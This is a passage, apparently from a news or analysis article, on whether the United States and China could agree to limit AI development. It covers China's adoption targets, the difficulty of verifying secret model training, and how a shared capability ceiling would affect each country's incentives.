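China's government has its own reasons not to slow down. In August 2025 it set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It has also shown some interest in cooperation, and at the September meeting Trump and Xi agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. That is far short of a limit, which would require each government to trust the other not to train models in secret. Inspectors could look for large data centres and track advanced chips, but would find it harder to tell what a data centre was computing.

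The form of the limit affects who would accept it. If the United States and China slowed their progress by the same proportion, China would stay behind, so it has little reason to agree. A shared ceiling on capability, like the one OpenAI proposes, would let China catch up while American companies waited at the ceiling. That might make it more attractive to China, but the United States would have to give up the lead that Trump has promised to keep.
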